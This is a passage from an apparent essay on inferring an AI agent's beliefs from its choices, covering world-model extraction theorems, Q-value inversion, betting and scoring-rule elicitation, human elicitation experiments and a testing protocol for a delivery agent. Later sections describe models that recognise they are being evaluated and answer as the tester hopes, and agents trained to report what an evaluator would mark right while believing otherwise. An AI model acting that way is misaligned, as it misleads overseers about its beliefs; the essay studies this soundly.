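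Tsakas's proxy method could still work, because the agent uses its credences in the ordinary way when the shutdown time is held fixed. Suppose that the depot keeps a maintenance list, that 45 percent of vans are on it, and that those vans are more likely to be shut down at noon. The tester offers the agent a choice between 10 parcels if the van is on the list and shutdown comes at noon, and a fixed number of parcels if shutdown comes at noon. The agent is indifferent when the fixed number is nine. When she offers the same choice for an evening shutdown, it is indifferent at four. Its credence that the van is on the list is therefore 0.9 if shutdown comes at noon and 0.4 if it comes in the evening. If its credence in a noon shutdown is r, then 0.9r + 0.4(1 − r) = 0.45, so r is 0.1. The tester could not have inferred this credence from the agent's direct bets on shutdown, but she can infer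 it this way provided that the agent doesn't care about the list for its own sake and has an overall credence of 0.45 that the van is on the list.

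## The case that competent agents reveal a model of the world

A tester who infers both an agent's aims and its beliefs from the same choices can often explain those choices by more than one combination of the two. In some recent machine learning results, the tester instead gives the agent its goals and assumes that it is good at reaching them, which leaves only the beliefs to infer. An agent can hardly reach many different goals unless its choices reflect how the world responds to its actions, so the tester may be able to work out a model of the world from those choices.

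Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, compare their method with two older ones. Planning derives a policy from a world model and a goal. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the goal from a policy and a world model. Their method infers the world model from a policy and a goal. This world model is an estimate of how likely each action is, in each situation, to lead to each possible next situation.

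### Agents that adapt to change

The idea goes back to *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024), which considers agents that keep making good decisions after someone alters the environment in a known way.

Suppose the bridge is closed on 30 percent of mornings, and the tester arranges to close it herself on a randomly chosen fraction q of all mornings. The chance of a closure becomes q + (1 − q) × 0.3. An agent that values only parcels should switch to the ring road when this chance reaches 3/8, which happens at q = 0.107. A tester who didn't know the original chance could work backwards from the switch:

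(0.375 − 0.107) / (1 − 0.107) = 0.3

Richens and Everitt proved that, for almost all decision problems of the kind they studied, an optimal agent's switching points determine a full causal model of everything that affects its utility. The exceptions are finely tuned cases in which changing some variable makes no difference to expected utility. The causal model specifies which variables influence which others, and with what probabilities. If the agent falls slightly short of the best expected utility, the tester gets an approximate model, with errors roughly proportional to the shortfall.

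The proof assumes that the tester knows the agent's utility function. If parcels counted double on closure days, the van would switch at a different q, and a tester who did not know this would calculate the wrong chance. The proof also covers only decisions that do not affect the environment, just as the van's choice of route does not affect the bridge.

### Competence as a definition

Over several days a van does change its situation, because where it can go tomorrow depends on where it drove today. Richens and colleagues studied agents that act over many steps like this because they wanted to settle an old dispute about whether such agents need world models. In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks proposed that the world is its own best model, and that intelligent behaviour can emerge without any internal representation of it.

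The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions. The agent always sees which state it is in and can get from any state to any other. P is the probability that a particular action in a particular state leads to a particular next state, and it never changes.

Goals are built from simple conditions, such as reaching a certain state at the next step or reaching it eventually. The tester can arrange conditions in a sequence or join sequences with "or". For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine through a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and raise the alarm. The depth of a goal is the number of conditions in its longest sequence.

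A bounded goal-conditioned agent is a policy π that takes in a goal ψ and the history so far, outputs an action, and satisfies

Pr(π achieves ψ) ≥ (1 − δ) × (the highest probability with which any policy achieves ψ)

for every goal of depth n or less. The number δ is the agent's maximum failure rate. With δ = 0.2, the agent achieves every such goal at least 80 percent as often as the best possible policy would. The definition does not require orderly preferences. It requires only success, which Richens and colleagues consider easier to defend as an assumption because we can measure it.

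They proved that the policy of any such agent determines an estimate P̂ of each transition probability P, with

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The left side is the error, which shrinks as the agent handles deeper goals or fails less often. If P is 0.3 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most 0.15 for goals of depth 21 and at most 0.05 for goals of depth 201. An agent that achieved only a tenth of the best success rate would still reveal P to within 0.05 if it kept up that rate for goals of depth 2,001.

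The probabilities of rare events are harder to recover. If the bridge is closed one day in a thousand, the estimate recovered from a perfect agent with goals of depth 21 could be off by 0.01, ten times the probability itself. An agent can succeed at goals of limited depth without learning about such closures.

### Finding the switch

The proof includes a procedure for extracting the model. Suppose the delivery agent now accepts goals as instructions, and the depot has a north gate and a south gate. The tester wants to know the chance that the van finds the bridge closed when it drives there. She proceeds as follows:

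1. She fixes a number of trips, say ten. This makes a goal of depth 21, with one condition for the first action and two for each trip (driving to the bridge and finding it open or closed).
2. She sets k to 0 and gives the agent an either-or goal. The van must either leave by the north gate today and find the bridge closed on at most k of its next ten trips, or leave by the south gate and find it closed on more than k of them.
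3. She notes which gate the van uses. She doesn't have to wait for the ten trips.
4. She raises k by one and gives the new goal to a fresh copy of the agent, and continues until a van first leaves by the north gate. Call the value at which this happens k*.
5. She estimates the chance of a closure as (k* − ½) / 10.

Repeating this for every combination of state, action and next state gives the whole model.

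If closures are independent from day to day and each has a chance of 0.3, the two branches have these chances of success:

| k | Closed on at most k of 10 trips | Closed on more than k |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | 0.97 |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.15 |

A good agent uses the south gate up to k = 2 and the north gate from k = 3, so the estimate is 2.5 / 10, or 0.25. The proof of the general error bound uses k*/10, which here gives exactly 0.3, but that is partly luck, because any chance between about 0.26 and 0.36 would make the agent switch at the same point. With 100 trips, the agent switches at k = 30, and the first formula gives 0.295.

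The agent doesn't have to be perfect. Using the north gate at k = 2 would succeed 38 percent of the time when 62 percent was possible, a failure rate of 0.38. An agent whose maximum failure rate is below 0.38 has to switch exactly where the perfect agent does.

### The gates as conditional options

Let h be the proposition that the bridge is closed on at most k of the ten trips. Leaving by the north gate is the option "success if h, failure if not", and leaving by the south gate is "failure if h, success if not". Ramsey's tester offered the same pair of options to find a proposition with a credence of one half. Here the tester raises k, making h more likely each time, until the agent's choice shows that its credence in h has passed one half. The tester then calculates what chance of closure on a single day would put the halfway point at that value of k. This requires no utility scale, because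 success and failure are the only outcomes.

That calculation depends on the days being independent. Suppose roadworks will close the bridge for all ten days or not at all, and the agent has a credence of 0.3 that they will. It then gives "never closed" a probability of 0.7, so the van uses the north gate at k = 0 and the tester's estimate is about zero. Richens and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the agent sees the complete state, which would include whether the roadworks had begun.

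The assumption of competence also replaces the assumption that a prize is worth the same in every state. Imagine an agent that cares twice as much about succeeding when closures are frequent. At k = 3 it compares 2 × 0.35 with 0.65 and uses the south gate. It switches only at k = 4, so the tester would overestimate the chance of a closure. But at k = 3 this agent succeeds 35 percent of the time when 65 percent was possible, so its failure rate is 0.46. If we know that an agent's failure rate is below 0.46 on every goal, we can rule out this weighting.

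### What the experiments recovered

Richens and colleagues tested a simpler version of the procedure, which compares unbroken runs of outcomes, in randomly generated environments with 20 states and 5 actions. In the van example, the tester would ask the agent to choose between finding the bridge open ten times in a row and finding it closed k times in a row. If the chance of closure is 0.3, the probability of ten open days (0.028) falls between those of two closed days (0.09) and three (0.027). The agent would therefore switch to the open run at k = 3, which gives an estimate of about 0.28.

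Each test agent built a model of its environment from 500 to 10,000 steps of random movement and planned its actions using that model. The extraction procedure had access only to the resulting policy. The researchers trained ten agents for each amount of experience and measured the average error in the recovered probabilities:

| Goal depth | Agents with 500 steps of experience | Agents with 10,000 steps |
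|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.034 |
| 200 | 0.155 | 0.031 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.031 |

All the agents failed completely at some goals, so none satisfied the definition of a bounded agent for any δ below 1. The procedure still recovered fairly accurate models from agents whose average failure rate was low.

The researchers gave these agents a model to plan with, so the experiment shows that the procedure can find a model the agent already has. It doesn't test the theorem's more surprising claim, that an agent trained without an explicit model acquires one anyway.

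### Agents that look one step ahead

The result does not hold for goals that the agent must achieve immediately after its first action. Richens and colleagues proved that even if an agent is perfect at achieving such goals, its choices are consistent with any particular transition probability having any value from 0 to 1.

Such an agent needs to know only which action gives it the best chance of success, not how good that chance is. If the van can't affect the bridge, all its actions serve the goal of having the bridge closed tomorrow equally well, whether the bridge closes on 1 percent of days or 99 percent. The gates avoid this problem because they commit the van to one of two predictions, and because repeated trips turn a small difference in the daily chance of a closure into a large difference in the chance of success.

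Ramsey's tester got an exact credence from a single day's bet because she could vary the size of the prize. That method isn't available for a goal that the agent either achieves or doesn't.

### Agents that randomize or cannot see everything

The 2025 theorem covers only agents that always choose the same action in the same circumstances. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends it to agents that choose partly at random, provided their failure rate is below one half. The limit is needed because an agent that picked a gate by tossing a coin would have at least half the best possible chance of success, yet its choices would reveal nothing.

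Cifuentes also shows that a series of much simpler goals, each with only two sequences of open and closed days, like the runs in the experiment, is enough to recover the probabilities. By comparison, at k = 2 one gate covers 56 of the 1,024 possible sequences and the other covers the remaining 968. With the simpler goals, the error also shrinks faster as the number of trips n grows, in proportion to (log n)/n instead of 1/√n.

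His theorem also holds when the agent sees little or nothing of its surroundings, which he finds counterintuitive. We could still give a van with no sensors goals about whether the bridge is really closed, and to choose the right gate it would have to know how often the bridge is closed. It might achieve a goal without ever finding out. If the goals concerned only what the agent observes, the theorem would not hold, since a van that observed nothing could achieve them perfectly without knowing anything about the bridge.

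Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, treats hidden facts differently. He describes each goal as a bet on what the agent will observe after certain actions, given everything it has observed so far. He first shows that even-odds bets are not enough to identify the probabilities. An agent that must bet for or against a closure will bet on a closure whether the chance of one is 0.6 or 0.9. Nayebi constructs two environments in which the best choice is the same for every such bet, although some of the probabilities differ.

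His solution is to replace the opposite bet with a lottery whose chance of winning is known. Suppose the tester offers ten choices between betting on a closure and entering a lottery, with winning chances of 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95. An agent for which a closure has a chance of 0.3 bets on the closure in the first three cases and enters the lottery in the other seven, so the estimate is 3/10. With K lotteries, the average squared error is at most

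2 × (average failure rate) + 1 / (4K²)

For a perfect agent and ten lotteries, this allows a typical error of 0.05. If the average failure rate is 1 percent, it allows 0.15.

Nayebi's version comes closer to measuring a credence. In the 2025 setting, the agent can always see whether the bridge is currently closed, so the recovered number is only how often closures follow a given action. Nayebi's version recovers the probability of an observation given the agent's evidence, which is what a well-informed agent's credence should be.

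### An agent with false beliefs

Richens and colleagues say they want to recover the environment's real dynamics, not the model the agent uses. Their theorem makes this possible by assuming that the agent succeeds. An agent whose beliefs are badly wrong won't succeed, so we can learn almost nothing about it from the theorem.

Suppose the bridge is closed on 30 percent of days, but the agent's credence in a closure is 0.6 for each day. It expects about six closures in ten trips, so it switches from the south gate to the north gate at k = 6. At k = 5 it still chooses the south gate, which succeeds only if the bridge is closed more than five times. That happens about 5 percent of the time, while the north gate would have succeeded about 95 percent of the time. With a failure rate of 0.95, the error bound for ten trips is 0.65, which barely constrains the estimate.

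Yet the switch at k = 6 still gives an estimate of 0.55, which is wrong about the bridge but close to what the agent believes. The experiment probably shows the same effect. The agents with 500 steps of experience had learned poor models, and deeper goals stopped reducing the error once it reached 0.155, presumably because the procedure had by then recovered those models, including their mistakes.

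Richens and colleagues show how to turn this into a result about belief by replacing the real probability of achieving a goal with the probability according to the agent's own model M. The agent must now choose actions whose probability of success under M is at least 1 − δ times the highest available. The rest of the proof is unchanged, and the procedure recovers M instead of the real environment. This account of belief requires less of the agent than Savage's theorem does. The agent can be imperfectly consistent with its own model, and it doesn't have to rank all its options, since the tester only needs to see which one it picks.

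But this version assumes that the agent has a model and acts on it, so we can't use it to show that the agent has one. The original version shows that a successful agent's policy contains accurate information about the world, but it applies only to agents whose beliefs are already nearly right. Neither version shows from choices alone that an agent has a particular false belief.

Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, describes a pizza drone whose map labels a highway as the delivery address, so it sets the pizza down in traffic. A drone with a correct map that wanted to block the highway would do the same. Consistent success at delivering pizzas would have ruled out both a bad map and a bad aim, but the failure could come from either. Competence here serves the same purpose as the standard of rationality that Wilder thinks we need before we can ascribe beliefs to a language model.

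Competence may also be hard to check. The tester can count how often the van succeeds, but δ compares this rate with the best that any policy could achieve. At k = 3, a 65 percent success rate is excellent if the chance of a closure is 0.3, but poor if the chance is 0.1, because choosing the north gate would then succeed 99 percent of the time. To judge the van's success rate, the tester therefore has to learn something about the bridge by other means.

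She also has to be sure that the agent is pursuing the goal she meant. Suppose she trained it using a camera at the bridge that was always right during training. The agent could have learned to pursue "the camera shows a closure", and its choice of gate would then reflect its expectations about the camera. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove a related result about agents that answer questions. If the feedback in training depends only on an agent's behaviour, it cannot guarantee that the agent will report its beliefs honestly, even when the feedback is always correct. The agent may instead learn to give the answers its evaluators would mark as right.

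Even an agent that has the intended goal and achieves it may not have beliefs in the functionalist's sense. Richens and colleagues note that they prove only that a policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses that model to plan. If the giant table of copied routes also listed a gate for every goal, the tester would extract the same model from it as from the original agent.

### An agent that cannot take new goals

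The delivery agent as first described has no input for goals, so the tester can't ask it to find the bridge closed on at most two trips out of ten.

The theorems need fewer goals than their statements suggest. To estimate one probability, Richens and colleagues use only about as many goals as there are trips, rather than every goal up to a certain depth. But few developers would train an agent to pursue such peculiar goals.

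An agent that follows instructions in ordinary language is easier to test. Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026) prove in *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* that agents able to carry out a range of such instructions must have partial world models, which cover the states and actions that matter for what users ask. If an agent handles objects on a table, simulated or real, its model might leave out everything beyond the table's edge.

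If the tester can look inside the agent, she may need hardly any goals. Many reinforcement-learning agents compute a Q-value for each action, which estimates how well things will go in the long run if they take it. Suppose the delivery agent's Q-value for the bridge route is 7.6 parcels. The route yields two parcels if the bridge is closed and ten if it is open, so

10 − 8 × (chance of a closure) = 7.6

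and the chance implied by the Q-value is 0.3. The route the van takes would have shown only that the chance was below 3/8.

*Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026) develops a general method for recovering world models from Q-values. In one experiment, the researchers trained an agent to move a simulated robot arm towards just four goals. Its Q-values were only roughly right, with a normalized squared error of 0.57, but the model recovered from them predicted the arm's movements with an error of 0.00012. In small grid worlds, between one and twenty goals were enough to recover the model, depending on how random the world was. Unlike the agents in the 2025 experiment, these learned Q-values without building an explicit model to plan with, so the result supports the claim that such agents acquire a model implicitly.

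Like a probe, this method measures something inside the agent. It works only if the tester knows what score the Q-values estimate. If the developer had counted parcels double on closure days, the same Q-value of 7.6 would imply a closure chance of 0.4.

When an agent has fixed aims and no Q-values to inspect, how much its competence reveals depends on what its training required. Nayebi stresses that an agent need not track differences that none of its goals test. If every simulated morning had offered the same two routes with the same numbers of parcels, the delivery agent could have performed perfectly by learning only whether the chance of a closure was above or below 3/8.

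## How to offer options that reveal a credence

On an ordinary morning, the van's route may show only whether the agent's credence in a closure is above or below 3/8. To narrow this down, the tester has to offer options on terms that ordinary routes don't provide. Applying Savage's theorem would require the agent's entire ranking of acts, which takes too many questions to collect, as the economist Paul Healy points out in *ExpEcon Methods*. Experimenters use shorter procedures, in which the agent states a number or chooses from a list, and what it receives depends both on its answer and on whether the proposition is true. A procedure is incentive-compatible if the agent does best by answering honestly. Healy and Kagel note that each popular procedure has this property under different assumptions, so a tester who picks one has to accept its assumptions about the agent.

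### Betting prices

In 1937 Bruno de Finetti defined a person's degree of belief by the price at which they would trade a bet in either direction. Suppose a ticket returns ten parcels if the bridge is closed and nothing if it is open. The agent names a price in parcels, and then the tester decides whether the agent buys or sells the ticket at that price. If the agent values each parcel equally, its expected gain is 10 × Cr(p) − price if it buys and price − 10 × Cr(p) if it sells, where Cr(p) is its credence that the bridge is closed. Any price except 10 × Cr(p) makes one of these negative. An agent that wants to rule out an expected loss therefore names three parcels if its credence is 0.3.

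An agent that can guess whether the tester will buy or sell has a reason to name a price other than the one it considers fair. If it expects her to buy any ticket that costs less than five parcels, it can name 4.9, sell the ticket, and expect to gain 1.9 parcels, while she wrongly concludes that its credence is 0.49. Tossing a coin to decide who buys doesn't help, because the agent's expected gains from buying and selling then cancel out, so every price is equally good for it. The price also depends on how the agent's utility rises with parcels, because it is stated in parcels. De Finetti's answer was to keep the stakes small, since a gently curved utility function is almost straight over a short range.

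### Matching probabilities

The tester can avoid both problems with a comparison like Nayebi's, between two bets with the same prize. She offers a choice between "10 parcels if the bridge is closed, 0 if it is open" and "10 parcels with chance r, 0 otherwise", where a random device with known chances settles the second option. The agent's matching probability is the value of r at which it is indifferent:

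Cr(p) × u(10) + (1 − Cr(p)) × u(0) = r × u(10) + (1 − r) × u(0)

Provided that u(10) and u(0) differ, the only solution is r = Cr(p).

To give the agent a reason to report this value honestly, the tester asks for a number q and then draws r at random, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. If r is above q, the agent gets the lottery with chance r. Otherwise it gets the bridge option. Economists call this the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak mechanism, or BDM, for probabilities, and Healy and Kagel trace it to work by Marschak in 1963 and Grether in 1981. The agent gets the bridge option with probability q. It gets a lottery with probability 1 − q, and the average chance of winning that lottery is (1 + q) / 2. Its overall chance of winning is therefore

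q × Cr(p) + (1 − q²) / 2

The slope of this expression is Cr(p) − q, so the chance of winning peaks when q equals Cr(p). An agent with a credence of 0.3 expects to win 54.5 percent of the time if it reports 0.3. If it reports 0.5, it expects to win 52.5 percent of the time, because whenever r falls between 0.3 and 0.5 it gets the bridge option even though the lottery offers a better chance.

The tester can also present the procedure as a list of choices, one for each value of r, and carry out one row at random. An agent that prefers the lottery at r = 0.4 gains nothing by misreporting this, since its answer in that row matters only if the tester picks that row. Healy says in *Explaining the BDM* that such mechanisms are incentive-compatible for anyone who never chooses a dominated gamble. He adds that they require expected utility preferences only if the agent also treats a lottery over lotteries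 as equivalent to a single lottery with the same overall chances.

The curvature of the agent's utility function no longer matters, because the agent compares only two outcomes. Matching therefore distinguishes the two agents that were both indifferent between three certain parcels and the bridge option. The agent that values each parcel equally matches at r = 0.3, and the agent with square-root utility matches at r = 0.55.

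But matching does not remove state-dependent utility. If a parcel is worth w times as much on closure days, the bridge option is worth w × Cr(p) prizes, counting a prize on an open day as one. The lottery pays on both kinds of day, so it is worth r × (w × Cr(p) + 1 − Cr(p)), and the agent matches at

r = w × Cr(p) / (w × Cr(p) + 1 − Cr(p))

With w = 1 and a credence of 0.3, r is 0.3. With w = 2 and a credence of 3/17, r is (6/17) / (20/17), which is also 0.3.

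### Scoring rules

A scoring rule pays for a reported probability according to how close it was to the truth. Under the quadratic rule, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier introduced in 1950, the tester might pay an agent that reports q

100 × (1 − (1 − q)²) parcels if the bridge is closed

100 × (1 − q²) parcels if it is open

Averaging these with the agent's credence as the weight gives

100 × (1 − Cr(p) × (1 − Cr(p)) − (q − Cr(p))²)

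The report affects only the last term, which is smallest when q equals Cr(p). This derivation assumes that each parcel adds the same utility. The agent with square-root utility cares more about avoiding a bad payment than about getting a very good one, so it reports a number closer to 0.5 than its credence. If its credence is 0.3, its best report is about 0.35.

The binarized scoring rule repairs this by paying in chances of a single prize. The agent wins with chance 1 − (1 − q)² if the bridge is closed and 1 − q² if it is open. An agent with a credence of 0.3 faces these chances:

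| Report | Chance of winning if closed | Chance if open | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 19% | 99% | 75% |
| 0.2 | 36% | 96% | 78% |
| 0.3 | 51% | 91% | 79% |
| 0.4 | 64% | 84% | 78% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 75% | 75% |

An agent that wants the largest overall chance of the prize does best to report honestly, whatever the shape of its utility. However, it has to combine the two middle columns correctly, and a report that is off by 0.1 lowers its chance of the prize by only one percentage point (half a point under matching). State-dependent utility distorts reports under this rule too.

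### Whether the incentives work on people

To find out whether an incentive produces honest reports, an experimenter has to know what an honest report would be. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, solved this by supplying the probability. In each of ten rounds, a random draw picked a red or a blue urn, and the experimenters told students at the University of Pittsburgh the chance that it had picked the red one, such as three in ten. The students then reported how likely the red urn was, under the binarized rule, with $8 at stake. Every group heard that accurate reports gave the best chance of winning. The groups, of about 60 students each, differed in what else they learned about the payoffs:

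| Information about payoffs | False reports | False reports when the stated chance was not one half |
|---|---|---|
| The chance of winning for each possible report | 41.5% | 52.8% |
| The same, plus a calculator for the overall chance | 32.5% | 39.8% |
| A verbal description of the rule, without the chances | 24.5% | 27.8% |
| No details | 21.7% | 20.3% |

The students who could see exactly what they stood to gain were the least honest. Their false reports differed from the stated chance by 17 percentage points on average, and more of these reports shifted towards 50 percent than towards the nearer extreme. Several students explained that reporting 50 percent guaranteed them a 75 percent chance of winning, whichever urn it was. Risk aversion did not predict who misreported.

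Two further treatments suggest that the payoffs themselves cause the false reports. One group began without the payoff details but saw after each round what chance of winning its reports had earned. Its rate of false reports rose from 21.7 percent in the first two rounds to 34.2 percent in the last two. Another group chose directly among the pairs of chances, without being asked about beliefs, and a large majority still failed to pick the pair with the best overall chance of winning.

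Such errors can change a study's conclusions. Danz and colleagues repeated an experiment on gender and competition in which participants estimate how they rank against others in an arithmetic contest. When participants were not given details of the payoffs, men put their chance of coming first 15 points higher than women did, after allowing for performance. The gap was 4 points, statistically indistinguishable from zero, when participants were given the details.

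Matching may have a similar problem. According to Sun (2022), in *Rethinking Incentive Compatibility*, false reports under the BDM mechanism also increased when experimenters revealed its incentives. Sun attributes this to misunderstanding. Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon compared methods online and found that numerate participants made fewer errors under BDM, whereas the binarized rule did badly at every level of numeracy, according to a summary of their study, *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?* They concluded that just asking people may be at least as accurate as either method, and costs less. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2024), in *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, go further and conclude that the incentives in the most popular methods discourage truthful reports.

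Unpaid questions also have drawbacks. Healy and Kagel list more noise and more default answers of 50 percent, and Danz and colleagues themselves cite earlier studies in which paid reports were better than unpaid ones. The students in the Danz experiment who were given no payoff details still had $8 at stake, so the experiment isn't evidence against paying people. It shows that a proof of incentive-compatibility doesn't establish how real subjects will respond to the incentives. Someone testing an artificial agent therefore has a reason to try any procedure first on propositions whose probability she has supplied.

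### What an artificial agent must want and believe

Ramsey's procedure requires a tester who has the power of the Almighty and can convince her subject that she has it. Someone who tests an agent in a simulator nearly meets the first requirement, because she can close the bridge, add parcels and rerun the morning. Convincing the agent of her power is harder. The procedure also assumes that the subject wants some of what the tester could provide.

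*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gives both difficulties as reasons not to test language models with the methods used on people. Matching requires only that the agent prefer the prize to no prize, which is less than the other procedures require. If the agent is indifferent between them, like Eriksson and Hájek's monk, every value of r is a match. An indifferent agent's policy will still output a choice in every row, so the tester could compute a credence from choices that have nothing to do with the bridge.

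Doubt about whether the tester will pay distorts the result if the agent trusts her more on one option than the other. If it thinks she is equally likely to break her word on either, the doubt cancels out, and the agent is still indifferent between the options when the lottery's chance of winning, r, equals its credence. But suppose it gives a 60 percent chance that she will honour a bet on the bridge and an 80 percent chance that she will honour a lottery. With a credence of 0.3, it is indifferent when 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.8 × r, so r is 0.225.

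A language model may have good reason for such doubts, since most prizes it is offered in tests are fictional. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues asked models to distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. Given one of each, the best model would have rated the test transcript as more likely to be a test about 83 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for people. A model that recognizes a test may expect no prize, or may choose whatever it thinks the tester hopes to see.

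The offer can also change the credence it is supposed to measure, as the dispatcher's bonus might. Suppose the agent starts with a credence of 0.05 in a closure, and thinks that people offer bets on the bridge five times as often on closure days. The offer raises its odds for a closure from 1/19 to 5/19, so its credence becomes 0.21. Matching would measure the new credence correctly, but the tester would learn little about the old one. Drawing r at random partly solves this problem, because a random number carries no information about the bridge, whereas a bookmaker's odds reflect the bookmaker's opinion. But being asked about the bridge at all still gives the agent evidence.

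Bets on the agent's own next action don't work either. Suppose its credence in a closure is 0.2, so that the bridge has an expected yield of 8.4 parcels and the ring road yields 7. The tester offers two extra parcels if the van takes the ring road this morning. The ring road now yields 9, and the van takes it. The tester has learned that the agent values two extra parcels more than the 1.4-parcel difference between the routes, but nothing about how likely the agent thought it was to take the ring road. Liu and Price (2019) argue in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction* that, in Ramsey's framework, such an offer is just a further reward for one of the options, because the agent decides whether the proposition it is betting on is true. They see no such problem with bets on what the agent will do on another occasion.

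### Training an agent to report its beliefs

It would be simpler if the developer could train the agent to say what it believes and then ask it. The theorem from Friedl and colleagues mentioned earlier rules out any guarantee of this from feedback on behaviour alone. They count an answer as honest if it is the value that the agent's own model of the world makes most probable, given what the agent has observed. Their theorem assumes the following:

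- An evaluator scores each answer by whether it matches the evaluator's best guess, and the score depends only on what the developers can observe.
- The evaluator makes no mistakes in training, but would make some in other situations.
- The training method is indifferent between agents that perform optimally in training. For all the developers know, it could produce any of them.
- The agent and the developers divide the world into the same variables, and the agent is never wrong about what it observes.

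Suppose the developers ask the agent whether the bridge is closed and grade its answers against the highway authority's web page, which was right on every day of training. As with the camera at the bridge, the agent could learn to predict the page instead of reporting the truth. Training wouldn't rule this out, because the agent would still get a perfect score. On the first day the page is out of date, this agent may know the bridge is closed and still answer "open".

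The theorem shows that this could happen, but not that it is likely. A stronger companion result covers almost all environments in which the answer affects only the score. In these environments, if the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the agent can learn to predict, every agent that is optimal in training gives the evaluator's answer even where it believes otherwise. Neither result covers methods that can distinguish between equally successful agents, for example by looking inside them, and Friedl and colleagues suggest using interpretability methods to provide feedback.

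The source of the agent's aims determines whether the theorem limits its choices as well as its reports. Friedl and colleagues separate their problem from the design of scoring rules and auctions, which take an agent's utility as given and make honesty its best choice in a particular situation. To learn what a painting is worth to the bidders, for example, an auctioneer has to hand it over to the winner. Training for honesty, by contrast, has to produce an agent that tells the truth even when nothing depends on its answer. So if an agent already wants parcels and the tester will deliver them, the theorem doesn't limit what its bets can reveal.

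However, the lemma behind the theorem applies to all behaviour. If two goals recommend the same actions throughout training, a training method that favours neither may produce an agent with either goal. A developer who trains an agent to want a prize, so that she can bet with the agent, may therefore get one that wants something else in new situations.

Bets also share the evaluator's problem, because the tester can settle them only by what she can observe. If she settles them by the web page, "10 parcels if the bridge is closed" is in practice "10 parcels if the page reports a closure". An agent with a credence of 0.3 in a closure, but only 0.2 that the page will report one, should match at 0.2, even if its aims are exactly what she intended.

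### A protocol for the delivery agent

Suppose a language model now plans the van's routes, and the tester can restart it from the same saved state as often as she likes. She wants its credence that the bridge is closed, given this morning's reports. She could proceed as follows:

1. Check that the prize matters. She offers ten parcels or none, and then a 60 percent or a 40 percent chance of ten. If the agent does not reliably choose the better option, she needs a different prize.
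2. Try the procedure on known chances. She tells the agent that an urn holds three red balls and seven blue ones, and finds its matching probability for red. It should be 0.3. She does this once with a full account of how the payoffs work and once without, as Danz and colleagues did, and keeps the version with smaller errors.
3. Give each row its own context. A fresh copy chooses between the bridge option and a lottery with chance r, for r = 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95. She never asks the same copy to state a probability. Yamin and colleagues keep the two questions in separate contexts because, in studies of people, stating a belief can alter later choices.
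4. Repeat each row. With 100 copies per row, the share that choose the bridge option has a standard error of at most five percentage points. The matching probability is the value of r at which the share passes one half. She swaps the order of the options in half of the trials, and if every copy gives an identical answer, she varies the wording as well.
5. Reverse the bet. She repeats the list with "10 parcels if the bridge is open, 0 if it is closed". The two matching probabilities should add up to 1.
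6. Vary the prize. She tries five parcels and twenty, and then something else that the agent has shown it wants. The matching probability should not move.
7. Check whether the offer is evidence. She gives some copies a ticket for ten parcels if the bridge is closed, whichever route they take, and gives other copies no ticket. If each parcel is worth the same to the agent, the ticket adds equally to both routes. If the copies that hold one take the ring road more often, the offer has probably raised their credence in a closure.

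Reversing the bet can also help correct for distrust. The agent that trusted lotteries more than bridge bets matched a bet on closure to a lottery with a 0.225 chance of winning. For a bet that the bridge stays open, it matches where 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.8 × r, so r is 0.525. The two figures add up to 0.75, the ratio of its trust in bridge bets to its trust in lotteries (0.6 / 0.8). Dividing 0.225 by 0.75 recovers the credence of 0.3. This works only if the agent trusts both bridge bets equally. A dislike of unknown odds, as in Ellsberg's urn, could also make the two figures add up to less than 1, and the tester would then not have this reason to divide by their sum.

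An agent that has a credence of 3/17 in a closure and counts closure-day parcels double would pass all these checks. It matches at 0.3 for a closed bridge and 0.7 for an open one, however many parcels are the prize. To detect the double counting, the tester needs the test described earlier, in which a fair draw in the simulator decides whether the bridge is closed.

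## What ordinary choices show when no bet is offered

Often nobody can offer the agent a bet. An accident investigator, for example, may have only the depot's log, which lists each morning's traffic report, the available routes and the route the van took. Each entry still limits what the agent's credence could have been, if the investigator knows what the agent stood to lose.

### Bounds from a log of routes

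Suppose that finding the bridge closed would cost the van ten parcels. A detour avoids that risk but costs c parcels whether or not the bridge is closed. If the agent values only parcels, and each one equally, it takes the detour only if

10 × Cr(p) ≥ c

One morning the van took a detour that meant delivering two fewer parcels, so its credence in a closure was at least 0.2. Another morning it turned down a detour that would have meant delivering four fewer, so its credence was at most 0.4. If the traffic report was the same on both mornings, the credence lies between 0.2 and 0.4.

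Each entry shows only whether the credence is above or below one threshold, which is the loss from the detour divided by the loss it avoids. A three-parcel detour would halve the interval, whichever way the van went. A one-parcel or five-parcel detour would add nothing, because the investigator could already predict the choice. Seeing the same choice again adds nothing for the same reason. If the van accepts the two-parcel detour on a hundred mornings, the investigator learns no more than on the first, which is that its credence is at least 0.2. If every detour at a depot loses about two parcels, years of records could still give the investigator no upper bound.

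She can combine entries only if the agent had the same evidence each time. If the van took the two-parcel detour in fog and refused the four-parcel one on a clear day, the two bounds apply to different credences. Sorting the log by traffic report avoids this mistake but leaves fewer entries in each group.

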